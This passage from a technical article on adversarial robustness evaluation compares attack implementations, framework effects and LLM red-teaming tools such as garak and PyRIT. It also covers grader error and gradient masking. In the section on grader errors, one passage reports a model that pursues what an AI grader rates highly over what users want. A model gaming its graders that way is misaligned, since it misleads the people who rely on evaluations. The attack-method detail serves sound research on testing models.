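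*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured this for gradient-based attacks. It tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six libraries and the attacks' original code, on five CIFAR-10 models and four ImageNet models. It reports 815 experiments in total, but its breakdown of 510 on CIFAR-10 and 140 on ImageNet adds up to 650.

Every attack had a budget of 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which compute predictions, and backward passes, which compute gradients. An attack that used one of each per step therefore got 1,000 steps. A wrapper counted the passes and saved the best adversarial example. When an image's budget ran out, the wrapper returned the correct class and a gradient of zero. The attack then kept running without an error but made no further progress on that image, while other images in the same batch could continue.

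The benchmark scores each attack by how close it comes to the best result that all the attacks achieve together. Let $A$ be the area under the curve of robust accuracy against the perturbation budget, $\rho$ the clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon_0$ the smallest budget at which the combined attacks reduce accuracy to zero. The score is

$$\frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{attack}}}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}$$

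Suppose a model has 90% clean accuracy and $\varepsilon_0$ is 8 pixel levels, so $\rho\,\varepsilon_0$ = 7.2. If the area is 2.4 for the combined attacks and 3.6 for one attack, that attack scores 3.6/4.8, or 75%. Cinà and colleagues average this score over the models. Some attacks scored very differently from one implementation to another:

| Attack and test | Higher score | Lower score | Difference between the implementations |
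|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, L1, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% (original code) | 26% (ART) | ART restarts five times, the original once |
| APGD, L∞, CIFAR-10 | 97.5% (original code) | 77.5% (ART) | As above |
| APGD, L∞, ImageNet | 97% (AdvLib) | 39.1% (original code) | Different loss functions |
| EAD, L1, CIFAR-10 | 70% (Foolbox) | 53.3% (ART) | ART makes about five backward passes per forward pass, Foolbox one |

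APGD is a gradient attack that adjusts its own step size. The version in AdvLib, a PyTorch attack library, outperformed the original code on ImageNet, so an attack's original code doesn't always give the best result.

The drop from 90.9% to 26% shows that ART's default setting suits this benchmark badly. APGD works at a fixed ε, so the benchmark runs it at about ten values of ε in turn to find the smallest one that works, which leaves about 200 passes for each value. With five restarts, a failed attempt can use 1,000 passes, and the budget may run out after only two values. In an ordinary test at one fixed ε with no limit on passes, extra restarts would make the attack stronger. The low score therefore does not mean that ART's APGD finds only a quarter of the adversarial examples.

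The two versions also differ in that the 90.9% in the paper's table of top attacks belongs to APGD-ℓ1, a variant adapted to the L1 norm. On one CIFAR-10 model, this variant scored 88.45% and ordinary APGD scored 72.36%, so the choice of variant probably explains part of the gap. The L∞ comparison is cleaner and shows a difference of 20 points.

Cinà and colleagues also found errors that make some attacks crash. The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack, a gradient attack that follows the decision boundary, crashes unless it first finds a misclassified starting point for every image. One attack in Foolbox and one in the TorchAttacks library crash because they read past the end of an array.

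The benchmark covers only gradient-based attacks, so its scores are not direct evidence about Square Attack or HopSkipJump. The choice of implementation probably matters for these attacks too, since two papers reported very different ImageNet results for HopSkipJump. The benchmark also counts passes with a PyTorch feature, so it compares libraries within one framework. It shows that two implementations can give different results even within PyTorch, which is a good reason to use the same implementation in every framework. It does not test whether Foolbox performs equally well in PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. The main evidence for that is EagerPy's automated test suite, which checks that operations behave consistently across frameworks.

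Sharing code also means that a flaw in it affects the results for every model tested. Rauber and colleagues say that Foolbox contains the reference implementation of the Brendel-Bethge attack. In AttackBench, Foolbox's version succeeded on only 38% to 43% of images against the CIFAR-10 models, even with no limit on perturbation size, when any working attack should approach 100%. A tester who ran only this attack on ten models would get consistent robustness scores that were all much too high.

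Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, advise testers to examine an attack's code and settings before relying on it. Testers can also run the attack on a public model whose robust accuracy under strong attacks is known. If the measured accuracy is far above the published figure, they should fix the attack before testing anything else.

### The same network trained in different frameworks

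Using a single tool to attack every model lets researchers test whether the framework itself affects robustness. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2018), in *An Orchestrated Empirical Study on Deep Learning Frameworks and Platforms*, trained the same four networks in TensorFlow, Theano and Torch (PyTorch's predecessor). Two read handwritten digits and two classified CIFAR-10 images. They then used Foolbox to attack 1,000 images per dataset that all the models classified correctly, and repeated each attack ten times.

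They found different robustness in different frameworks, but no framework was consistently best:

| Network | Most robust version | Least robust version |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-1, digits | Torch | Theano |
| LeNet-5, digits | Theano | Torch |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | TensorFlow | Not stated |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | TensorFlow | Torch |

The ranking depends on only two attacks, the fast gradient sign method and one that changes single pixels, because the third, the Boundary Attack, succeeded on every image. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign of weak models, but they mention no limit on how far the final altered image can be from the original. Without such a limit, the attack should reach 100% success on almost any model.

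Their robustness index also hides how much attack success rates differ between models. For each attack, it gives 0 to the model with the lowest success rate, 1 to the model with the highest, and a proportional value to the one in between. Success rates of 50.0%, 50.1% and 50.2% would produce the same index values as 10%, 50% and 90%.

The larger problem is that the study can't separate the framework's effect from the effects of everything else that varied. Guo and colleagues attacked one selected model for each network and framework. The TensorFlow version of VGG-16 had trained for 85 epochs (passes through the training data) and reached 82.6% accuracy, while the Torch version had trained for 95 epochs and reached 86.4%. Even with identical settings, two training runs in one framework start from different random weights and can end with different robustness. Repeating the attacks ten times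 averages out randomness in the attacks but not in the training.

Another experiment in the study suggests that the differences come from training. Guo and colleagues trained models in Theano, converted their weights to TensorFlow and Torch, and got identical predictions on the test data. But they did not attack the converted models, and images near a decision boundary are more sensitive to small numerical differences than ordinary test images. To settle the question, a tester would have to attack the same weights in every framework and train perhaps ten models per framework with different random seeds. If robustness varied as much within a framework as between frameworks, the choice of framework would not matter.

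### Models without gradients and complete systems

Translating gradients doesn't help with models that have no gradients. Foolbox 3 supports PyTorch, TensorFlow and JAX. ART has supported all scikit-learn classifiers and pipelines since version 1.0, according to release notes reproduced by Safety CLI. A pipeline chains preprocessing steps to a classifier, for example filling in missing values and rescaling each column before a random forest predicts. A query-based attack treats the whole chain as one function.

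Treating a model as a black box also discards information that a tester may have. Each leaf of a decision tree covers a box-shaped region of inputs, bounded by thresholds. A tester who can read a single tree can measure the distance from an input to every box with a different label, and the shortest distance is the exact minimum perturbation. A tester limited to queries has to search for the thresholds. Finding one income threshold between 0 and 100,000 to within 1 takes 17 queries, and the tester doesn't know how many thresholds there are. ART includes a separate attack for decision trees. In a forest of several hundred trees, the boxes overlap in so many combinations that the exact calculation is generally impractical, so query-based attacks are more useful there.

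Testers can also use queries to test the system that people use, including its image decoder, resizing and any filters. This deployed version can differ slightly from the one the developers tested. When Guo and colleagues moved a TensorFlow ResNet-20 to an iPhone, its accuracy on 10,000 images went from 83.05% to 83.09%, so the outcome changed for at least four images. They did not test the phone versions for robustness.

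Testing the deployed version can be slow. Classifying 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with VGG-16 took 3.7 seconds on a computer with a graphics card and 2,202 seconds on a Nexus 6P phone. At that speed, a 10,000-query attack on one image would take 37 minutes on the phone. It is faster to attack the desktop version and send only the final images to the phone, which can classify 1,000 of them in less than four minutes. This shows which attacks also work on the phone, but it misses weaknesses that exist only in the phone version.

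A test of the complete system doesn't show which part failed. If a service misclassifies an altered photograph, the cause could be the network or the way the service shrinks images. Where the owner allows it, the tester can wrap the network on its own and send it the same image after correct preprocessing. If the network alone classifies the image correctly, the preprocessing is the likely cause.

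### How long the test code lasts

When frameworks go out of use, so do the attacks written for them. Theano and the original Torch, two of the three frameworks that Guo and colleagues chose for their popularity in 2018, are missing from the current lists of supported frameworks for ART, Foolbox and CleverHans. ART 1.20.0 dropped TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, along with the attacks that existed only for them, according to NewReleases' *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox 1.20.0*. CleverHans has ended support for TensorFlow 1, and its notes on GitHub direct users to a folder of old code.

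An attack that uses only predictions avoids this problem. A tester can still run HopSkipJump on an MXNet model with the newest version of ART by writing a prediction function for `BlackBoxClassifier`. But the attack library itself also ages, and public records show little recent work on the main ones:

| Tool | Newest version | Latest recorded activity | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 1.20.1 | Release in July 2025 | TensorFlow 2, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn, XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost, GPy; other models through a prediction function |
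| Foolbox | 3.3.4 | Release in March 2024 | PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX |
| CleverHans | 4.0.0 | Code change in April 2024 | PyTorch, TensorFlow 2, JAX |
| Counterfit | 1.1.0 | Code change in October 2023 | Any model with a suitable prediction method |

ART is the most active of the four. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* recorded 27,716 downloads, including automated ones, over 30 days in mid-2026, but the newest version was almost a year old by then. The list of frameworks it supports comes from PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) v1.20*. ART's online documentation still lists TensorFlow 1 and MXNet, so the release notes are the better place to check.

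PyUp dates Foolbox's newest release to March 4, 2024. On the release page, Rauber and colleagues say they test with PyTorch 1.10.1 and TensorFlow 2.6.3 and expect newer versions to work in general. Foolbox depends on each framework's gradient functions, so a change to those functions could break it without affecting a query-only attack.

Anaconda's *cleverhans* lists the CleverHans package as last updated in July 2021, while Ecosyste.ms recorded the last change to the code in April 2024. The date for Counterfit also comes from Ecosyste.ms, in a record from March 2025. Microsoft still gives setup instructions for Python 3.8. Counterfit runs attacks from other libraries, so it can stop working when any of them changes.

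Old code is not necessarily a problem for established attacks. The Square Attack algorithm, for example, has not changed since 2019. But a library can't include attacks that appeared after its last release, so none of the releases in the table has GuidedRay or RIBA, both from 2026.

Security flaws are a more serious reason to want active maintenance. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-31229 adversarial-robustness-toolbox* (2026) describes one in ART up to version 1.20.1. A component for running ART on Kubeflow, a system for machine-learning jobs, loads PyTorch model files without restricting them to weights, so someone who plants a malicious file can run their own code on the tester's system. Red Hat's record listed no fixed version as of its last update in July 2026. A tester who only queries a hosted model avoids this risk because they never open the model file.

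Queries also make it easier to keep using an old library. The tester can install the attack library with the Python and NumPy versions it requires, run the model in a separate environment with current software, and connect the two through a local web address. Either side can change without breaking the other, as long as the request format stays the same. Foolbox's gradient-based attacks can't be split this way without extra code, because EagerPy requires the attack and the model to be in the same program.

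## The same design applied to language models

A chat model can also be wrapped in a single function that takes a conversation and returns text. But the wrapper contract for classifiers assumes a fixed list of classes and a model that stays the same, and usually neither assumption holds for a chat model.

### What changes in the contract

A tester can compare a classifier's prediction with a stored label, but most questions to a chat model have many acceptable answers, and the right one may depend on who asks and when. For example, US registration deadlines, mail-ballot procedures and polling places vary by place and change with every election, as States United's *AI and Elections* explains. The tester therefore needs a grader to determine whether each reply is a failure. The grader can be a keyword search, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

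Replies also vary by chance, because chat models usually generate text by random sampling. If a model gives a forbidden answer in 2% of its replies to a prompt, the chance of seeing at least one in 50 attempts is 64%. Suppose model A fails 2% of the time on each of 100 prompts, while model B always fails on two of the prompts and never on the other 98. Both fail in 2% of replies on average, but after 50 attempts at each prompt, A has failed at least once on about 64 prompts and B on two. A chat model's failure rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of attempts and how failures were counted across them, much as robust accuracy is hard to interpret without the norm and ε.

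The operator of a chat app normally puts its own instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's text, and may add search results or filters. The tester often can't see these additions. The same model can behave differently through the developer interface (API), which may leave out the app's instructions.

Providers can also replace the model behind a name in the middle of a test. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put the same questions to twelve models repeatedly. Some questions had answers that should have stayed constant, so a change in those answers suggested a model update. A tester can run a small version of this check by sending the same twenty questions at the start and end of each day.

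A wrapper for a chat model should therefore return a record of each reply, not just the text. In this sketch, `send` is a function written for one provider:

```python
import time

class ChatModel:
    def __init__(self, send, model, settings):
        self.send, self.model, self.settings = send, model, settings

    def __call__(self, conversation, attempts=10):
        records = []
        for _ in range(attempts):
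            reply = self.send(self.model, conversation, **self.settings)
            records.append({
                "time": time.time(),
                "conversation": conversation,
                "requested": self.model,
                "version": reply.get("version"),      # if the provider gives it
                "settings": self.settings,
                "text": reply["text"],
                "stop_reason": reply.get("stop_reason"),
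            })
        return records
```

The stop reason helps the tester separate complete replies from those that hit a length limit or triggered a filter. A grader given only the text could mistake an empty reply for a refusal.

### The parts of garak, PyRIT and Inspect

Three open-source tools divide the work in similar ways. Nvidia's garak scans language models for known kinds of failure. Microsoft's PyRIT is a toolkit for red teaming, or testing a system by attacking it. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), runs many kinds of evaluations, including tests of ordinary ability.

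| Part | garak | PyRIT | Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model connector | Generator | Target | Model provider |
| Test generator | Probes, with optional buffs | Datasets, attacks and converters | Dataset and solver |
| Grader | Detectors | Scorers | Scorer |
| Log | Report | Database of conversations and scores | Log files |

In garak, each probe sends prompts designed to trigger a particular failure, and detectors check the replies for it. Buffs alter the prompts before they are sent, for example by paraphrasing or translating them. A harness runs the probes and detectors, and an evaluator turns the detectors' results into scores. The generator can connect to a local model or a commercial API, and the same probes work with either.

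PyRIT supports single-turn and multi-turn attacks. Its targets include OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face models, as well as any system with a web address, so a tester can attack a whole application. Microsoft notes that one attack can have several targets and that a scorer can also use a target. A run may therefore involve one language model under test, another that writes the attack messages and a third that grades the replies. An update to any of the three can change the measured failure rate.

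PyRIT stores conversations, scores and attack results in a SQLite or Azure SQL database, according to Microsoft. If the grader is faulty, the tester can grade the stored replies again without querying the model. Regrading fully corrects the results of a test with fixed prompts, but only partly corrects those of an attack that used the scores to choose its next message.

An Inspect evaluation is a task that combines a dataset of inputs, a solver that produces the answers and a scorer. To test another model, the user changes one argument:

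```
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model google/gemini-3.5-flash-lite
inspect eval simpleqa.py --model hf/meta-llama/Llama-2-7b-chat-hf
```

The first command calls Google's service and the second runs a model locally. UK AISI lists built-in support for more than 20 providers. Inspect also has functions for finding and reading the logs of earlier evaluations, whether stored locally or in the cloud.

The short command hides choices that can affect the results, such as which interface to use. OpenAI has two interfaces for its models, the older Chat Completions and the newer Responses. According to UK AISI's *Model Providers*, Inspect uses Chat Completions for GPT-4 models and Responses from GPT-5 onwards, unless the user overrides this. GPT-6 Luna can call functions through Chat Completions only with its reasoning turned off, so a tester who used that interface for every model to keep the tests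 uniform would be testing an agent that acts without reasoning first.

### How the connector changed a benchmark score

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based puzzle games, shows how large such effects can be. The games come without instructions, so a model has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the model's performance with a human baseline.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official test software, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and summarised old messages. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced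 about a sixth as much output.

ARC Prize now reports ARC-AGI-3 results under two setups, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard setup gives every provider's model the same minimal interface and lets it carry forward notes it selects. The second setup, the provider adapter, also uses the provider's own features for retaining reasoning and condensing long conversations. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes ARC Prize's results for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which scored 70.3% in the standard setup and 100% with the adapter.

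| Model | Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Not stated | 70.3% | 100% |

The connector also changes how much the other settings seem to matter. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affects GPT-6 Astra's score. In the standard setup, the score ranges from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, and it is higher with no reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with its reasoning turned off writes more of its thinking into the visible notes, which the standard setup keeps.

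The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* compares the 99.9% that OpenAI publicised with the 62.7% from the standard setup. Those figures also come from different effort levels. At maximum effort in both setups, the gap is 35.9 percentage points rather than 37.2.

The Decoder reports that ARC Prize defended a uniform setup without provider-specific settings as the fairest way to compare models. OpenAI prefers settings that match its own products. Both choices are reasonable for different questions, but a score for one company's model run through an adapter is not comparable with a score for another company's model run on the standard setup.

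ARC-AGI-3 measures skill at unfamiliar games, not adversarial robustness, but the same connector settings could also affect a robustness test. For example, a connector that deletes old messages may remove the start of a multi-turn attack before the model receives the end.

### A dispute about election answers

Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describe a test of seven AI platforms before the US midterm elections. The researchers took questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions and collected 151,872 answers covering 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

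NPR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had questioned the result for Claude. Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The testers said they got comparable results on the web.

One of the election safeguards listed in Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) is directing people to accurate voting information. An app can do that with a notice or an extra instruction that never reaches a program using the developer interface. Anthropic's objection is therefore plausible, but if the web results were comparable, the missing safeguards explain little of the error rate.

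To compare the developer interface and the web directly, researchers would send the same questions through both on the same day and hide from the graders which route each answer came from. If the error rate were 33% through the developer interface and 23% on the web, about 310 independent answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Three of the seven platforms (Gemini, AI Overviews and AI Mode) belong to Google, so the study compares products as much as companies' models. The questions came from ordinary searches and nobody optimised them to make a model fail, so the study is not an adversarial robustness test.

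### When the grader is wrong

Suppose a model fails in a share $r$ of its replies. A grader catches a share $s$ of the failures and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the acceptable replies. The measured failure rate is

$$r_{\text{measured}} = s\,r + f\,(1-r)$$

With $r$ = 2%, $s$ = 90% and $f$ = 3%, the measured rate is 4.7%, more than twice the true rate, and about 62% of the flagged replies are acceptable. If testers know $s$ and $f$, they can solve the equation for $r$, which gives the true rate on average.

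Repeated attempts make a false alarm more likely. If the grader's errors are independent, a model that never fails still has a 78% chance of at least one flag in 50 replies to the same prompt. An attack that keeps whatever the grader flags will collect these errors and may steer towards them. A person or a second, different grader has to read a language model's flagged reply to confirm the failure, whereas one more query can confirm an adversarial example for a classifier.

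The tested model can exploit the grader too. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even when the user wanted something else. If the grader rewards a cautious tone, for example, a model might score well by adding warnings to an answer it should not have given.

Human grading needs checks as well. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study of chatbots' election answers, separates "ground-truthing", which establishes the correct answer, from "response coding", which classifies the reply. This separation is useful because even a careful coder will mark correct replies wrong if the answer key is outdated.

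To estimate $s$ and $f$, people should grade a sample that includes replies the automatic grader passed. At a true failure rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 replies contains only about four failures, too few to estimate $s$. Oversampling flagged replies helps find more failures, as long as the calculation corrects for the oversampling. The tester also has to estimate the error rates separately for each model, because one model's style may cause more grading errors than another's.

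### Comparing vendors over repeated runs

The election study includes one test of robustness to ordinary variation. In September the researchers added Spanish versions of four questions for Arizona, Nevada and Texas. This is a metamorphic test, since translating a question should not change whether a voter gets an answer. Across the platforms, 32% of the Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

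That is a large gap, but the 32% combines refusals, which may come from the model's training or a filter, with errors, which may come from the connector. Separate counts would show whether the models handle Spanish worse or the services fail more often.

Comparing companies' models also requires an estimate of how much the results would change if the tester ran everything again. For $n$ prompts with failure probabilities $p_i$ and $k$ independent attempts at each, the standard deviation of the average failure rate between runs is

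$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(1-p_i)}{k}}$$

If a test tries each of 200 prompts once and the model has a 10% chance of failing on every prompt, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 percentage points, and two runs will often differ by 3 points. If the model always fails on 20 of the prompts and never on the others, every run gives exactly 10%. The rate would still vary by about 2 points across fresh sets of 200 prompts, even though the identical results make it look more precise. Repeating the same prompts measures the randomness of the replies, not how well the prompts represent other attacks.

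garak's command line has an option for bootstrap confidence intervals. A bootstrap draws many new samples from the recorded results, with repetition, and measures how much the failure rate varies between them. When each prompt has ten replies, the tester should resample whole prompts with all their replies. Treating the replies as independent would usually make the interval too narrow, because replies to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

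Sending every model the same prompts makes a comparison more precise, but small differences can still be due to chance. Suppose one model fails on 28 of 200 prompts (14%) and another on 20 (10%), with 10 failures in common. The first then fails alone on 18 prompts and the second alone on 10. If both models were equally likely to be the one that fails on each of these 28 prompts, a split at least this uneven would occur nearly a fifth of the time.

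## Black-box and white-box results compared

White-box attacks usually find more errors than black-box attacks, and they need less computation. For a CIFAR-10 image, one forward and one backward pass give the slope of the loss for all 3,072 input values, and together they take about as much computation as three forward passes.

A black-box tester needs 6,144 queries to measure the same slopes by finite differences. If the tester uses random directions, 5,000 queries give one estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 0.67, by the formula given earlier for NES. The white-box tester could calculate over 1,600 exact gradients with the same amount of computation as those 5,000 queries. Square Attack doesn't estimate gradients, so the only way to measure how much worse it does than a white-box attack is to run both on the same models.

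### The gap on adversarially trained models

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and ran each of its four attacks separately on 49 models:

- **APGD with cross-entropy loss** takes 100 gradient steps to raise the usual training loss. It starts with large steps and halves them when progress stalls.
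- **Targeted APGD** uses a different loss and aims at nine wrong classes in turn, with 100 steps for each.
- **Targeted FAB** also makes nine runs of 100 steps, but looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error.
- **Square Attack** makes one run of up to 5,000 queries.

The table gives robust accuracy in percent for models trained on adversarial examples. The first five are CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 in L∞, and the last is an ImageNet model at 4/255. The gap is the accuracy under Square Attack minus the accuracy under all four attacks together, in percentage points.

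| Training | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted | FAB, targeted | Square Attack | All four | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With extra unlabelled images | 89.69 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 | 7.1 |
| With pre-training | 87.11 | 57.23 | 54.94 | 55.27 | 61.99 | 54.92 | 7.1 |
| With early stopping | 85.34 | 57.00 | 53.43 | 53.83 | 61.37 | 53.42 | 8.0 |
| Standard | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 9.1 |
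| Fast, single-step | 83.34 | 45.90 | 43.22 | 43.74 | 53.32 | 43.21 | 10.1 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 63.4 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 28.4 | 46.8 | 27.6 | 19.2 |

For the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models at this budget, the gap is 7 to 10 points. Cross-entropy APGD beat Square Attack on all ten, using 100 forward and 100 backward passes per image, while Square Attack used up to 5,000 forward passes. Targeted APGD alone came within 0.24 points of the full ensemble on these models, so Square Attack broke almost no images that the gradient attacks had missed.

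The ImageNet gap is about twice as large. Larger images have more values to search, which probably explains part of the difference, but the table has only one ImageNet model.

An earlier paper, *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018), found a smaller gap using SPSA, which estimates gradients much as NES does but moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model kept 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD. SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images.

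The gap can be far larger on other kinds of models. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results for a face classifier trained with MID, a privacy defence meant to make outputs depend less on inputs. At ε = 0.031, the classifier kept 88.8% accuracy under Square Attack, 0.9% under cross-entropy APGD and 0% under all four attacks together. Without MID, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 0.2%. MID evidently hinders Square Attack without removing the adversarial examples, so a tester with only query access would have mistaken it for excellent protection.

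Randomised models are also hard to attack with queries. In one test by Croce and Hein, a randomised ensemble had a clean accuracy of 82.39%. Square Attack, averaging 20 outputs at each of 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy only to 78.61%. Cross-entropy APGD, averaging 20 gradients per step, reduced it to 48.81%.

### How a model hides its gradient

In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues call gradient-based attacks "fast but brittle". They are brittle mainly because of gradient masking, where a model has adversarial examples but no gradients useful for finding them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on this effect. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

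One of these defences, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, so the slope is zero. At the next threshold the code jumps, so the slope is undefined. The encoding therefore blocks ordinary gradient steps.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real encoding in the forward pass and substitutes a smooth approximation in the backward pass. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but still useful. An adversarially trained model with thermometer encoding had kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack, and BPDA reduced this to 30%. Adversarial images from a substitute model had already reduced accuracy to 67%, which was a warning sign because it was lower than the accuracy under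 the white-box attack.

A gradient can also vanish through rounding. For logits $z_i$, probabilities $p_i$ and true class $y$, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the true class's logit exceeds every other logit by at least 110, each wrong class has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸ or less. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds that to zero and $p_y$ to 1, so every term is zero. The attack then has no direction to move in, and the measured robust accuracy equals the model's clean accuracy.

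Dividing all the logits by a constant restores the gradient without changing any prediction. Croce and Hein instead designed a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the logits:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. If the logits are 12, 7 and 2 and the first class is correct, the loss is −5/10 = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 100 does not change the loss. Targeted APGD uses a version of this loss.

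If a model resizes each image by a random amount, a gradient computed at one size may not help an attack at the next. Attackers usually handle this by averaging gradients over many random draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EoT).

### Models on which queries find more errors

Query attacks can get past some kinds of masking because they measure the effect of a change large enough to matter, instead of the slope at a single point. Uesato and colleagues tested a classifier that first compresses each image as a JPEG, a step with no useful gradient. Its accuracy was 15% under a transfer attack and 0% under SPSA. PixelDefend, which uses a second network to clean each image before classification, had 75% accuracy under the strongest attack its developers had considered. SPSA reduced this to 10%, and Athalye and colleagues independently reduced it to 9% with BPDA.

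Andriushchenko and colleagues found a similar effect with Square Attack on a handwritten-digit model that was trained against L∞ perturbations but tested in L2. The table gives robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.5:

| Attack | Computation per image | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1 start | 69.2% |
| PGD | 10 starts | 51.3% |
| PGD | 100 starts | 36.0% |
| Bandits | up to 10,000 queries | 32.4% |
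| SimBA | up to 10,000 queries | 75.8% |
| SignHunter | up to 10,000 queries | 94.9% |
| Square Attack | up to 10,000 queries | 2.4% |

Two of the query attacks did worse than a single PGD run, so a black-box attack won't necessarily reveal masking. SignHunter did worst because its L2 version tries only perturbations that change every value by the same amount.

More computation sometimes makes a weak gradient attack effective. A digit model trained with the defence clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy after one PGD run and 4.1% after 10,000 restarts. Square Attack reduced its accuracy to 6.1% in a single run of up to 20,000 queries.

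The k-winners-take-all (k-WTA) network keeps only the strongest signals in each layer, so its scores jump as the input changes. Croce and Hein measured 39.99% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD, 32.34% under targeted APGD and 20.44% under Square Attack. FAB found no adversarial examples. Ten runs of Square Attack with 10,000 queries each lowered accuracy to 8.0% on a sample of 500 images.

Square Attack also matched or beat the best gradient attack on all nine of Croce and Hein's handwritten-digit models. It led by 0.6 to 5.6 points on eight models and tied at zero on the ninth. One of these models has a certificate proving that its robust accuracy is at least 93.32%. Square Attack reduced that model's accuracy to 93.97%, so its true robust accuracy is between those two figures.

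### What the comparison can diagnose

Carlini and colleagues draw a general rule from such cases. If a gradient-free attack beats a gradient-based one, the gradient-based attack is probably faulty, because it has more information to work with. They also apply the rule to individual images. A query attack should break very few images that a gradient attack doesn't, and the tester should look for what those images have in common.

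Croce and Hein's results show how well the rule works. Their main results include 28 CIFAR-10 models at L∞ budgets of about 8/255. Square Attack beat cross-entropy APGD on seven of these models. Targeted APGD beat Square Attack on six of those seven, so changing the loss and the targets was enough to fix the white-box test in those cases. The table shows five of the seven, followed by two models for which the rule gave no warning.

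| Defence | APGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | APGD, targeted | All four | Warning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 64.42 | 59.12 | 37.29 | 36.64 | Yes |
| Adversarial interpolation | 71.40 | 66.88 | 37.54 | 36.45 | Yes |
| Controlled level sets | 79.67 | 47.99 | 41.16 | 40.22 | Yes |
| Replacement for the softmax loss | 89.48 | 35.82 | 0.00 | 0.00 | Yes |
| k-WTA | 39.99 | 20.44 | 32.34 | 18.50 | Yes |
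| Sensible adversarial training | 56.64 | 61.30 | 35.93 | 34.22 | No |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 59.09 | 64.22 | 33.61 | 29.35 | No |

On the last two models, cross-entropy APGD overstated robustness by at least 22 and 30 points, respectively. Square Attack overstated it even more, so comparing the two attacks did not reveal the problem. A stronger query attack might have revealed it, since RayS found many errors that PGD missed on a model trained with the "Sensible" method.

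RobustBench flags an evaluation as potentially flawed if the model's robust accuracy is lower under Square Attack than under the gradient attacks. This flag is good evidence of a problem, but its absence is weak evidence that the evaluation was sound.

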